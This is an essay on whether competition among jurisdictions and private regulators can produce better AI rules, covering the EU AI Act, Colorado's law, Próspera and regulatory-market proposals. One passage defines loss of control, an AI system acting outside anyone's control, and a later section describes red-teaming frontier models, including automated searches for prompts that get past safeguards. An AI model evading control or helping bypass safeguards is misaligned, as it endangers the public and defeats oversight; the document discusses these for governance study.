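# Regulatory entrepreneurship and AI risk: can competition between rule-makers produce better rules?

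## What regulatory entrepreneurship means

Regulatory entrepreneurship means inventing and promoting new rules or new ways of regulating. Lawyers also use the phrase in an older, narrower sense, for a company whose business plan depends on changing the law. The broader sense matters in debates over artificial intelligence because AI changes faster than legislatures act, and nobody yet knows which rules work. A government that writes one comprehensive law and then waits may act too late and choose the wrong rules. This is a reason to try several rules, watch what happens and keep the good ones. Such trials are much harder to justify when a failure could kill a great many people, and most of the disagreement is about when they are still justified.

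### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the time lag the *pacing problem*, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The European Union's AI Act is an example. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants but not for spam filters. The 108-page proposal contained the word "chatbot" once, The Japan Times (2023) reported. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the law. The model behind a chatbot can serve thousands of different uses, so it does not fit well in a law that sorts systems by use. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, and the EU published the finished law in July 2024.

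The delay continued while companies waited for technical standards that would spell out how to comply with the rules for high-risk systems. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The two standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026. By then the EU had amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules, the last of which will apply from August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, called the amendments more cosmetic than real and said they had only given Brussels more time.

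*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) gives a more favourable account of this history. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, warned of the gap in August 2021. EU governments began discussing it that November and had agreed on some duties for general-purpose systems by late 2022. Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the new chapter, so the account is partly a defence of Uuk's own work, but it seems right about the drafting. It is less convincing about the timing, because the duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025 and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT.

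Not knowing what works may be the harder half of the problem. In May 2024 Colorado enacted one of the first broad AI laws in the United States. It placed a duty of reasonable care on companies that build or use "high-risk" systems and required annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The state delayed the start date from February 2026 to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops both requirements, keeps duties of disclosure and record-keeping, and starts in January 2027. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. The old law never took effect, so nobody knows whether its impact assessments would have caught a biased hiring tool.

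Even so, legislators keep proposing rules. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports over 1,000 AI bills across the states in 2025 and over 800 more in 44 states and Washington, D.C., by March 2026.

Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks. In 1980 David Collingridge described what scholars now call the *Collingridge dilemma*. Early in a technology's life a government can still steer it but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are plain the technology is too entrenched to change easily. An essay in Lawfare argues, however, that legislators err more often by rushing than by waiting, because mistakes written into law are hard to undo, and that rules for AI should therefore have a limited duration. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, warn that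 governments stretch laws written for other industries to cover AI, and that these patches accumulate as "regulatory debt". Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, sees small experiments as part of the answer, because they give regulators quick feedback and limit the damage when a rule or a product fails.

### Three kinds of entrepreneur

A government can be the entrepreneur. The legal scholar Philip Weiser calls this "entrepreneurial administration", and The Regulatory Review's *Should We Run Agencies More Like Businesses?* (2017) recounts his main example. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency started Energy Star, a voluntary label for energy-efficient computers and monitors, with no assurance that a voluntary scheme would change anything. The agency extended the label to more and more products, and when critics showed that the reporting was open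 to fraud, it began requiring independent laboratory tests. Weiser wants agencies to be more willing to start small, fail in public and repair their schemes.

Individual officials can also be regulatory entrepreneurs. Jabotinsky and Cohen (2019), in *Regulatory Policy Entrepreneurship and Reforms*, studied two reforms in Israel, one in competition law and one in banking. They used the term "regulatory entrepreneurs" for regulators who risk their own position to push a reform through, and noted that most regulators prefer to avoid disturbing the status quo.

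A private body can also invent a way of regulating and sell it. For example, a firm might build software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and tests the AI models that approve its loans. Supporters of this approach doubt that public agencies would ever build such tools, and expect competing firms to build them if the law creates paying customers.

In its established legal meaning, regulatory entrepreneurship is building a business that depends in large part on getting the law changed. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) gives Uber, Airbnb and Tesla as its best-known cases. A draft of the same article (Barry and Pollman, 2016) contrasts such companies with ordinary lobbyists. American carmakers have long fought stricter fuel-efficiency rules, but they were not founded on a plan to make cars legal. Google's self-driving car business does fit the definition,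 because Google entered it intending to persuade states to open their roads, even though its search engine needed no such change. Pollman and Barry acknowledge that the boundary is a matter of degree.

No single doctrine unites these three activities. People who want governments to experiment tend to talk about sandboxes or "laboratories of democracy", an American phrase for states trying policies that others may copy. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* draws on a related academic theory, "experimentalist governance". People who want private firms to supply oversight talk about regulatory markets or private governance. Someone can admire state experiments but distrust private regulators and reject Uber's methods.

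### Some basic terms

*Regulatory competition* occurs when jurisdictions (countries, US states, special zones) change their rules to attract firms, investment or residents, or to influence one another. They can compete without offering laxer rules. In 2026, during political turbulence in the United States, Austria tried to attract leading AI laboratories by promising legal stability. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, thought this insufficient without matching computing power. Jurisdictions can also influence one another by example. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* calls the influence of California's early data and AI laws the "New California Effect".

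*Regulatory arbitrage* means moving or restructuring an activity to come under more lenient rules. Unlike regulatory entrepreneurship, it leaves the rules themselves unchanged. Ahern notes that arbitrage gets much harder where many countries share one set of rules, as they do under the AI Act.

A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised, time-limited trial in which a firm tests a product under adapted or relaxed rules. Each EU country should have at least one for AI in operation by August 2027. An *outcome-based rule* states the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the method. For example, a rule could cap how often a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice instead of requiring a doctor to read every answer.

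A *spillover* is a good or bad effect of a decision outside the jurisdiction that made it. *Preemption* occurs when a higher level of government displaces the rules of a lower one. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for federal AI rules that would supersede state laws. Quartz reported that the White House argued a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help China. Preemption can increase or reduce protection, because a federal law could set a strict standard for everyone or remove strict state laws and replace them with little.

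### Competing over methods, competing over levels

Suppose two states agree that a medical chatbot may give dangerous advice in at most one in 100,000 conversations. One state has doctors check a sample of conversations. The other lets the company choose its own safeguards but makes it pay for every injury. The states are competing over the *method* of reaching a safety goal. If one method proves cheaper or more reliable, the other state can copy it, and patients are no worse off.

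Now suppose the neighbour raises the cap to one conversation in 1,000 to attract the company. That is competition over the *level* of safety, and a state can win it by giving people less protection. People usually fear a *race to the bottom*, in which each jurisdiction weakens its rules to avoid losing business, leaving all of them worse protected. Competition over levels isn't always bad, because levels can also rise, and residents who badly need medical advice might reasonably accept more risk to get it sooner. But anyone defending a lower level has to say who bears the extra risk and whether they agreed to it, while someone defending a new method only has to show that it reaches the same goal at lower cost.

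This distinction depends on measuring the result, which is often difficult with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), written with contributions from over 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap". One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises this as tests before release often failing to predict how a system will behave once millions of people are using it. Where regulators can't measure safety, they can't tell a cheaper method from a lower level of protection. For example, supporters of Colorado's replacement law could call disclosure a lighter way to provide the same protection against discrimination, while critics could call it less protection. The original law never took effect, so there are no results to show who is right.

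### Which harms stay put, and which can be undone

The room for trial and error depends equally on whether the harm from a bad rule stays where the rule was made and whether anyone can undo it. A government that suffers from its own bad rule has a reason to fix it, but people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays local** | A biased hiring tool | A harmful medical chatbot |
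| **Spreads** | The same hiring tool, sold across borders | A model that helps make a biological weapon; loss of control of an AI system |

A product's place in the grid depends on both what it does and whom it reaches. If a state allows a biased hiring tool and local employers use it, the state can later ban the tool and make the employers compensate the applicants they turned away. This is only a partial remedy, because some applicants will have lost years of a career. A medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose may kill a patient, which no remedy can reverse. But if the patients live in the state that approved the chatbot, their families vote there, and the legislature has both the evidence and the motive to act. If a company sells either product over the internet to people elsewhere, the product moves down a row, because those people had no say in the rule.

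A biological weapon belongs at the bottom right wherever its makers got their help. A contagious pathogen can spread across borders, so the jurisdiction that hosts an AI developer gets the jobs and taxes while everyone else shares the danger. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that major developers released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons. Those results don't prove that the danger exists, and people disagree about how much regulation they justify.

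Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In early 2026 the international report judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving steadily in areas relevant to autonomous operation. Governments have no past cases to learn from, and people might not recover from the first serious one.

The categories in the grid can overlap because the same *frontier model* (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) may power both the hiring tool and the chatbot, and may also be able to answer questions about pathogens. A state can experiment freely with rules for hiring software, but experimenting with rules for the underlying model affects the risk of all four harms at once. General-purpose models similarly upset the EU's plan to regulate AI by use.

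### The positions and what divides them

Some people want jurisdictions to compete because they think many attempts will find good rules sooner than one central attempt. Others want governments to set safety goals and make AI companies buy oversight from competing, licensed private regulators. A third group wants a *common minimum rule* for the gravest dangers, which every participating jurisdiction must meet and may exceed. Companies that change the law by acting first seldom offer a theory of governance, though their defenders credit them with exposing bad laws that nobody else had a reason to fight. A person can consistently favour open competition between rules for hiring tools and a common minimum for biological weapons, so the disagreement is largely about which risks need a common minimum.

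Evidence could help settle several of the disputed points. These include whether governments use what they learn from trials, whether competition strengthens or weakens protection, and whether the public gets a better law when a company moves first or just has to accept what the company has already done. Another is whether anyone can measure the safety of an AI system well enough to hold rival regulators to the same standard.

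Politics also limits the choice between common rules and competition. Lancieri's *AI regulation* studies how countries and companies manoeuvre to protect their interests in the contest over AI rules. It forecasts fragmentation and "occasional bursts of cooperation", because countries have too much at stake to let a foreign power dominate. If that is right, supporters of common rules need a plan for the years before countries agree on them, and supporters of competition need to explain what would stop a disaster that begins in the most permissive jurisdiction.

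## The case for letting jurisdictions compete over AI rules

The argument for letting governments try rival rules is much older than AI. Its most famous statement comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann (1932), a US Supreme Court case about Oklahoma's licensing of ice companies.

### From ice to AI

In 1925 Oklahoma began requiring a licence to make and sell ice, which a state commission could refuse if a town didn't need another ice plant. The US Supreme Court struck down the law in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, though he conceded that nobody knew whether such controls would help an economy in depression, and that they might make things worse. Scientists and inventors had made progress by trial and error, and he thought courts should let legislators work the same way. He wrote that a single state could "serve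 as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

Oklahoma's ice law kept new businesses out of the market, so the argument for letting states experiment supports strict rules as well as loose ones. But the argument holds only when a failed rule does no harm outside the state that adopted it. If the ice law failed, Oklahomans paid too much for ice, and people in Ohio were unaffected. An AI rule would have to meet the same condition.

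The economist Charles Tiebout added the idea that people can choose between governments by moving. *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) addresses the problem that people have a reason to understate how much they value public services, such as a park or a police force, because they hope to enjoy them while others pay. Tiebout's solution was that towns offer different bundles of taxes and services, and people reveal what they want by where they live. For example, a family with children picks a town with good schools, and a golfer picks one with a municipal course.

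For this to work perfectly, people must be free to move, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from and not depend on a local job. Each town must have an optimal size and try to reach it by attracting residents or keeping them out. Its services must not help or harm neighbouring towns. Tiebout knew this last assumption was false, because a town gains when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and loses when its neighbour's policing is lax. He accepted that towns might need to combine some services where such effects are large.

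In Tiebout's model, people sort themselves among towns whose taxes and services are fixed, so the towns never invent new policies. The model therefore gives a reason for variety in AI rules that would hold even if everyone knew exactly how each rule performed, because places have different needs. A country with too few doctors, for example, might sensibly accept a riskier medical chatbot than a country with plenty. Otherwise the model fits AI loosely, because it is usually the developer who moves, and people can't escape a pathogen made with a neighbouring state's AI model by living in a state with stricter rules.

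Howell (2024), in *Competition in AI Regulation*, applies the argument to AI. Howell, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, compares rules to products. Howell argues that when an industry is new, neither firms nor governments know how best to govern it, and people can learn which rules serve society best by comparing the results of rival arrangements. Howell's example is broadband, where the EU had stricter rules than the United States on sharing networks and treating all traffic equally, and got less and later investment in new fixed lines.

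Howell thought the worst outcome for AI would be quick agreement on one global rulebook, because any mistake in it would hold the industry back everywhere. The EU's AI Act might become that rulebook through the "Brussels effect", in which companies apply EU rules worldwide and other governments copy them. Howell preferred the American arrangement of 2024, in which companies could choose among competing voluntary guidelines from a federal standards agency, industry groups and the G7, and legislators could later write the most widely adopted into law. The same reasoning counts against the federal preemption that the White House requested in 2026, if Congress would replace fifty sets of state rules with a single untested set.

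Broadband is a less clear example than Howell suggests. People care about what they pay for a network as well as how much is invested in it, and Europe and the United States differ in much besides their rules. Voluntary guidelines have a bigger problem because companies choose which ones to follow. A guideline might win because it protects the public or because it requires little of them. In an interview published as *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), Howell answered that developers have no interest in releasing something harmful, and mentioned a Stanford count of 123 AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number beside the volume of use. The count is some evidence about everyday harms, though only recorded ones. It is very weak evidence about rare disasters, because it would include none until the first one happened.

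Howell also advised governments to wait for more information before regulating, since early rules often guard against the wrong danger. Early motoring laws required a man with a flag to walk in front of the car because people were used to runaway horses. That's a fair warning, but it's hard to reconcile with the case for competition, because if every government waits, there are no rival laws to compare.

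### How many rules become one good rule

Competition improves rules only if five things happen in turn: variation, observation, comparison, copying and the abandonment of failures.

Variation requires jurisdictions to put different rules into force, because nobody can see how a rule works until companies have to obey it. Colorado abandoned its AI law before companies had to obey it, so other states learned something about lobbying from it but nothing about impact assessments.

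Comparing rules by observation requires someone to record what happened under each one, including embarrassing results. This works best for harms that appear quickly and often. A state can find out within a year whether a hiring tool rejects too many older applicants, if employers keep the records and let someone see them. Regulators get almost no feedback on a rule meant to prevent an event that might happen once in thirty years.

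To compare rules fairly, observers then have to separate each rule's effect from other differences between the places. They also need to agree on what to measure. If one state's rule produces cheaper medical advice and another's produces fewer injuries, the figures alone won't show which state did better.

Jurisdictions do copy each other's laws. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, recounts that ten states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. The copiers evidently hadn't studied the text closely, let alone its effects. Competition improves rules only if officials copy what worked and their own circumstances are similar enough for it to work again.

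Finally, governments must abandon rules that fail. This is hard because companies build products around bad rules, lawyers and auditors earn fees from them, and the officials who introduced them would rather not admit a mistake.

### What several attempts are worth

A simple calculation illustrates how much competition could improve rules. If rules range in quality from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), and a government is equally likely to write a rule of any quality, the expected score for one government is 0.50. If *n* governments write their rules independently and everyone adopts the best one, the expected score is *n*/(*n* + 1).

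The best of *n* rules scores below a value *x* only if all of them do, and the chance of that is *x*ⁿ. So the chance that the best rule scores above *x* is 1 − *x*ⁿ. Adding up this chance over every *x* from 0 to 1 gives the best rule's expected score, 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or *n*/(*n* + 1).

Five jurisdictions can therefore expect 0.83 and ten can expect 0.91. Going from one jurisdiction to five adds 0.33, while going from five to ten adds less than 0.08, so a handful of real alternatives would be worth a lot even if most countries didn't experiment.

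These figures assume that all five steps go perfectly. The table gives the average score ten jurisdictions can expect if some steps fail.

| What the ten jurisdictions do | Expected average score |
|---|---|
| All write their own rules, then all adopt the best | 0.91 |
| Five copy the other five before results arrive, then all adopt the best | 0.83 |
| All write their own rules, then five adopt the best and five keep what they have | 0.70 |
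| Eight copy the other two before results arrive, then all adopt the best | 0.67 |
| All copy the first rule | 0.50 |
| All write their own rules, but nobody can tell which is best | 0.50 |
| All know which rule is best, but nobody switches to it | 0.50 |

Early copying shrinks the gain because if ten jurisdictions share two original rules, only two rules have been tried. This part of Howell's worry about the Brussels effect is sound. The gain disappears if nobody can observe the results, because jurisdictions can then only pick at random. It also disappears if they know which rule is best and ignore it.

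The calculation favours competition in one way, because it treats governments as guessing blindly. A well-informed central regulator might do much better than 0.50 at the first attempt, though it would need to reach 0.83 to match five blind guessers. It could also make five attempts, one after another. If each attempt took three years to write, enforce and judge, the central regulator would need fifteen years to try five approaches, while five jurisdictions working at the same time could try them in three. Because AI changes so fast, this time saving may be the greatest advantage of competition.

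With more attempts, the worst rule also tends to be worse. Its expected score is 1/(*n* + 1), or 0.09 with ten jurisdictions, and some people have to live under it until their government replaces it. That may be acceptable for hiring tools. But where one jurisdiction's failure could cause irreversible harm everywhere, the worst rule matters more than the best.

### Why governments might run too few experiments, or the wrong ones

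The argument so far has assumed that jurisdictions experiment willingly. In practice, each government may prefer to let another go first, because a politician who tries a new rule takes the blame if it fails, while the neighbours can copy it for nothing if it succeeds. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) credits *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) with describing this free-riding and how it discourages politicians who want to stay in office from experimenting. Strumpf describes Rose-Ackerman's model a little differently, saying that politicians gain or lose according to how their policies compare with their neighbours' but don't react strategically to what the neighbours do.

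Strumpf added strategic behaviour between regions. In the basic version of the model, two regions each choose between a familiar policy with a known payoff and a new one with an uncertain payoff, see the results, and choose again. They usually experiment too little because neither considers what the other would learn from its trial. The problem gets worse when the regions are very similar, since a neighbour's trial is then nearly as informative as one's own, and when there are more regions to wait for. In those conditions, a central government would experiment more because it counts the benefit to everyone.

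Strumpf also found a reply to this objection. When several new policies are available, a region learns more by trying one that its neighbour hasn't tried, so the hope of learning from others can produce variety. AI regulation looks like this case, because a state can choose between audits, liability, licensing, disclosure and many combinations. Strumpf assumes that a central government must apply the same policy everywhere, which isn't always true.

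Callander and Harstad also asked which policies governments would choose to test. Two states might want somewhat different rules for medical chatbots. Ideally, each would test a rule slightly closer to its neighbour's preference than it would like, so that the neighbour could use the rule if it worked. Callander and Harstad found that a self-interested government may instead move its rule away from what its neighbour wants, to make copying unattractive and force the neighbour to run its own experiment.

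The distortion can be large. Suppose each experiment succeeds one time in three and costs a quarter of what a success is worth. Suppose also that the two states' preferred rules lie 0.4 apart on a policy scale, and that a state's dislike of a rule grows with the square of its distance from the one it prefers. By Callander and Harstad's formulas, the ideal experiments would be about 0.22 apart, but the states would choose experiments more than 0.6 apart. If the states were nearly identical, only one would experiment and the other would copy it. Very different states would each test their own preferred rule and have less use for each other's results.

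One remedy is to make a state that copies a successful rule pay the state that developed it. Another is for a central government to let the states experiment first and later impose one state's rule on all of them. Each state then wants its own rule to be chosen, and a rule with broad appeal has a better chance. In the model, this second remedy can work better than leaving the states alone only when experiments usually fail and there are few states. Federal preemption of AI laws might work this way if Congress waited for results and adopted the most successful state law, but not if it overrode the state laws before then.

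Callander and Harstad found that making a successful policy harder to copy can leave both states better off, because each is less tempted to wait for the other to experiment. Competition needs open results for good rules to spread, but when governments publish everything they learn, they also reduce the reward for finding those rules.

These models mostly leave out some of politicians' motives, such as attracting companies or becoming known for bringing AI under control. The large number of state bills suggests that free-riding hasn't stopped legislators from proposing rules. The worry that they will write rules nobody else can use is harder to dismiss, because a state that wants to attract AI companies has no particular reason to design a rule its rivals can adopt.

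### Special zones

Special zones take the case for competition furthest. A national government marks out a small area, suspends much of its ordinary law there and lets someone try another system. A country can have many zones, and people who dislike a zone's rules can stay out.

The biggest success is Shenzhen, in southern China. Mark Lutter, whose nonprofit promotes new cities with their own rules, describes it in Cato Unbound's *Local Governments Are Changing the World*. Shenzhen had 30,000 residents in 1980. In 1981, its first year as a special economic zone, it attracted over half of all foreign direct investment in China. The government soon extended similar policies to 14 coastal cities, and by 1992 to the capitals of inland provinces. Because one national government chose the sites and spread the policies, Shenzhen is better evidence for local trials than for competition between independent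 governments. Lutter admits that no other country, leaving aside Dubai, has achieved sustained growth this way. The economist Lant Pritchett replied that a country with good institutions doesn't need such a city and one with bad institutions will plunder it.

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is a more radical attempt. Honduras approved it in December 2017 under a law that let zones write most of their own rules. *Creating the First Honduran ZEDE* (Brimen et al., 2021) explains how it works. Brimen founded the company behind Próspera and the other authors also have ties to it, so the paper is a good guide to the zone's design but less reliable on its merits.

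In Próspera, a firm in one of nine regulated industries, including health, finance and energy, can choose to follow the rules of Honduras or one of 30 other listed places, such as Japan, Germany or the United States. It can instead ask Próspera's council for a new rule, which becomes available to every similar firm. A firm that does neither faces triple damages if it injures someone. Firms must also carry liability insurance, with annual limits of $20,000 to $3 million, depending on the industry. Any resident can take a firm to arbitration for breaking the rules it chose, and the loser pays the costs.

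This arrangement lets a firm borrow a rulebook that another country has already tested, and in principle it gives insurers a reason to check what their customers are doing. But Próspera weakens that incentive by capping premiums for compulsory cover and arranging an insurer of last resort for firms that no other company will insure. A few million dollars of cover would also pay for very little of the damage from an epidemic. The founders seem to have recognised that some dangers need different treatment, because a separate statute governs biohazards and radioactive materials.

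The best-known experiments have been in biotechnology. Heather Sullivan, in Good Authority's *You want to live in a Freedom City?* (2025), reports that a clinic in Próspera offered a gene therapy for about $25,000. The investor Patri Friedman had gene therapy in Próspera, replaced the bacteria in his mouth and had a Tesla key implanted in his hand. These customers got treatments they couldn't have bought in the United States, which is a benefit if the treatments work. But other governments learn very little from sales to consenting customers about whether to permit the same treatments, unless somebody follows the patients for years and compares them with similar people who went untreated.

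The founder of at least one other zone, Ciudad Morazán, borrowed many of Próspera's regulations. Ciudad Morazán was meant for working-class Hondurans and planned for 9,000 residents, but had 200 in 2023. Próspera had about 2,000 in 2025, including "e-residents" who may never have lived there.

Honduras has since tried to end the experiment. The Supreme Court had rejected an earlier zone law in 2012, but Congress then dismissed four of the judges who had voted against it and passed a new version in 2013. Congress unanimously repealed that version in 2022. At the end of that year, Próspera and its affiliates filed a claim for $11 billion, about a third of Honduras's annual output, at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. In 2024 the Supreme Court annulled the constitutional amendments underlying the zones. Próspera was still operating in April 2025, when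 Good Authority described the claim as unresolved.

Honduras also left ICSID for almost two years and rejoined on 16 August 2026, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años* (2026). The zones were still legally void that September, according to Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026).

Brimen and colleagues presented Honduras's investment treaties as a guarantee of legal stability, which investors understandably want before they build a city. But that guarantee can make a failed or unwanted experiment expensive to abandon. Honduras faces a claim for $11 billion, while Oklahoma could have repealed its ice law for almost nothing. Anyone who wants to use zones to test rules should settle in advance how an experiment ends and who bears the loss.

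### Freedom cities and AI

Donald Trump promised in 2023 to found up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land in the United States. Próspera's representatives were among those drafting legislation and meeting officials in 2025. Such cities would mainly add freedom from *federal* law. A state can already change its own rules on medical licensing, but it can't exempt a company from Food and Drug Administration rules. If Congress created a zone with that power, the United States could test alternatives to rules that now apply nationwide.

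Some supporters do have AI in mind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) discusses zones as a way to get AI into heavily regulated work such as medicine. Utah had let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 low-risk drugs, under a waiver that covered only that company. Negotiating waivers one company at a time is slow and invites favouritism, whereas a zone could suspend the restrictive rule for everyone inside it. The foundation accepts that zones could also encourage regulatory arbitrage and a race to the bottom.

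This proposal covers the use of AI in a clinic or a business, not safety rules for the developers of frontier models. The case for experimenting with an AI doctor is fairly strong when all its patients have chosen to enter the zone, because they accept the risk and other places can study what happens to them. The risks from a frontier developer, however, would extend beyond the zone.

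## The case for competing private regulators under public goals

When jurisdictions compete, each government decides both how to regulate and how much protection to give. A *regulatory market* would separate those decisions. Government would decide how safe a product must be, private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to meet that standard, and every company in the industry would have to hire one of these regulators.

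Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, now at the AI developer Anthropic, first proposed such a market for AI in December 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the current version of the proposal. Clark isn't neutral, because Anthropic would be one of the companies buying the oversight.

### Who does what

Hadfield and Clark start from two weaknesses in existing regulation. Governments often lack the technical skill to turn a goal such as "don't discriminate" into a test that an AI system can pass or fail. So they tend to leave the details to industry standards bodies, which have that skill but don't answer to voters. In 2021, for example, the International Organization for Standardization published a document listing statistical measures of bias in AI systems. Choosing between these measures means deciding what counts as fair, and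 Hadfield and Clark think courts and elected governments should make that decision.

A government can also write the test itself, as China has done for chatbots. The Chinese standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Developers know exactly what to do, but Hadfield and Clark note that nobody knows how the standard will affect the quality and cost of the systems. A developer that invents a better test must still run the official one.

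In a regulatory market, the government would first set an outcome. This could be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public confident that the roads are safe. Private regulators would apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Each carmaker would have to sign a contract with a licensed regulator and pay its fees, but could choose the regulator and switch later. The regulator could write rules, inspect the carmaker and fine it.

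One regulator might collect driving data from its clients' cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous habits before they cause a crash. Another might rely on test tracks. The government would count the crashes among each regulator's clients and revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients crashed too often, even if those clients liked its prices.

Regulators would compete on cost and method, but all would have to meet the goal. This would give the public the benefits of competition without the danger of regulators competing over how much safety to require. As with rival state rules, this works only if the government can measure the result.

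Companies spend billions on making AI more capable and very little on tools for overseeing it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, builds its own tests for frontier models, so Hadfield and Clark, among others, seem to go too far when they doubt that public agencies would ever fill the gap. But a single agency that settles on one approach has no rival to show it a better one.

### Testing for help with biological weapons

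Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example concerns *red teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The goal is to reduce the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon.

The government first announces when it expects to license testing companies and when every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one. Because of this deadline, anyone who starts a testing company can expect customers. Nonprofits that already do this work, such as METR and Apollo Research, could raise money to expand, and engineers might leave AI developers to found competitors.

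A group of experts then decides who gets a licence. No single number measures this danger, so the experts start with the principle that a tester must be able to give high confidence that even the best available attacks on a model won't help terrorists produce any of the toxins on an official US list. The experts decide what "high confidence" means, judge the first applicants, check on them often and add firmer requirements as they learn.

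Suppose one licensed tester hires virologists to question the model by hand, while another trains a second AI model to search for prompts that get past the safeguards. If the automated search finds the same weaknesses at a tenth of the price, developers will switch to it, and the first tester will have to improve or close.

Biological attacks are so rare that the government can't check results as it could with cars. The experts would therefore end up judging the testers' methods, which is the technical work the market was supposed to do for the government.

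The government could partly solve this by attacking a sample of the models that licensed testers have passed. If officials get dangerous help from an approved model, they have direct evidence that the tester missed something. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar check for drones with facial recognition, in which officials would try to break into the software themselves. For frontier models, the government would need a red team about as good as the private ones.

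### Seven regulators and three countries

AI companies sell worldwide, and governments seldom agree on detailed rules. Hadfield and Clark cite an effort to harmonise medical device regulation that began in 1992 and had failed after twenty years, largely because countries couldn't coordinate changes to their laws. They think a regulatory market could spare companies much of the burden of conflicting rules while letting each country keep its own goals.

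Their example is facial recognition software, which ought to work about equally well for different demographic groups. Seven private regulators offer to oversee it, and each country licenses those whose methods it trusts.

| Regulators | Method | Canada | Japan | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Check that the training data represent all groups | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
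| 4, 5 and 6 | Run statistical tests on the software's results | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| 7 | Ask a panel of people, like a jury, whether test cases look fair | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

A company that hires Regulator 1 can sell its software in Canada and Japan. It may have to meet a different target in each country, but it prepares for only one kind of inspection. If it hired Regulator 4, it could sell in all three countries. A company that prefers the jury can sell in Canada and the Emirates, but would have to hire a second regulator to enter Japan.

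Small countries could benefit as well, because they could license a regulator that a richer country had already examined. Hadfield and Clark also mention *mutual recognition*, in which one jurisdiction accepts a common standard that a private regulator has tested in another. This would save more work, but it can spread mistakes. If Japan accepted every regulator that Canada licensed, instead of making its own licensing decisions, a Canadian mistake about juries would affect Japan too. Regulators would then have a reason to apply wherever licences were easiest to get. Countries that recognise each other's licences therefore need to agree on a minimum standard for granting them.

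Hadfield and Clark expect companies to lobby Japan to accept the jury method. They prefer this to a treaty because Japan would keep the legal right to reverse its decision. This approach is reasonable for facial recognition, where a bad licensing decision mostly hurts people in the country that made it, but less reassuring for biological weapons, because a pathogen can cross borders.

### Voluntary certification and company experiments

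*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which government would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would get protection from *tort* claims (lawsuits over injury or damage) when customers misuse their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to carry out a cyberattack, for example, the victims generally couldn't make the developer pay.

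Ball wants the private bodies to oversee whole companies instead of individual models. Developers change their models almost weekly, and legal definitions of a frontier model quickly go out of date. Many early definitions would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main training run. Overseeing the company would also cover its security, research practices and the models it uses only internally. A private body could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

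Ball's scheme is voluntary, so it must offer developers something better than the existing legal system. For example, a developer that expects misuse claims to cost it $30 million a year will join if certification and the extra safety work would cost $10 million. If such lawsuits rarely succeed and it expects to pay only $2 million, it will stay out. Voluntary certification therefore works best where courts already hold developers responsible for misuse.

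When developers join, the people they harm lose some of their ability to sue. The public gains only if the higher standard prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. Legal protection is also a weak incentive to join when the risk is catastrophic, because a company can't lose more than it owns, no matter how many people a pathogen kills.

Ball does share Hadfield and Clark's belief in competition. He declines to say which approach to oversight is best and wants several private bodies so that people can find out.

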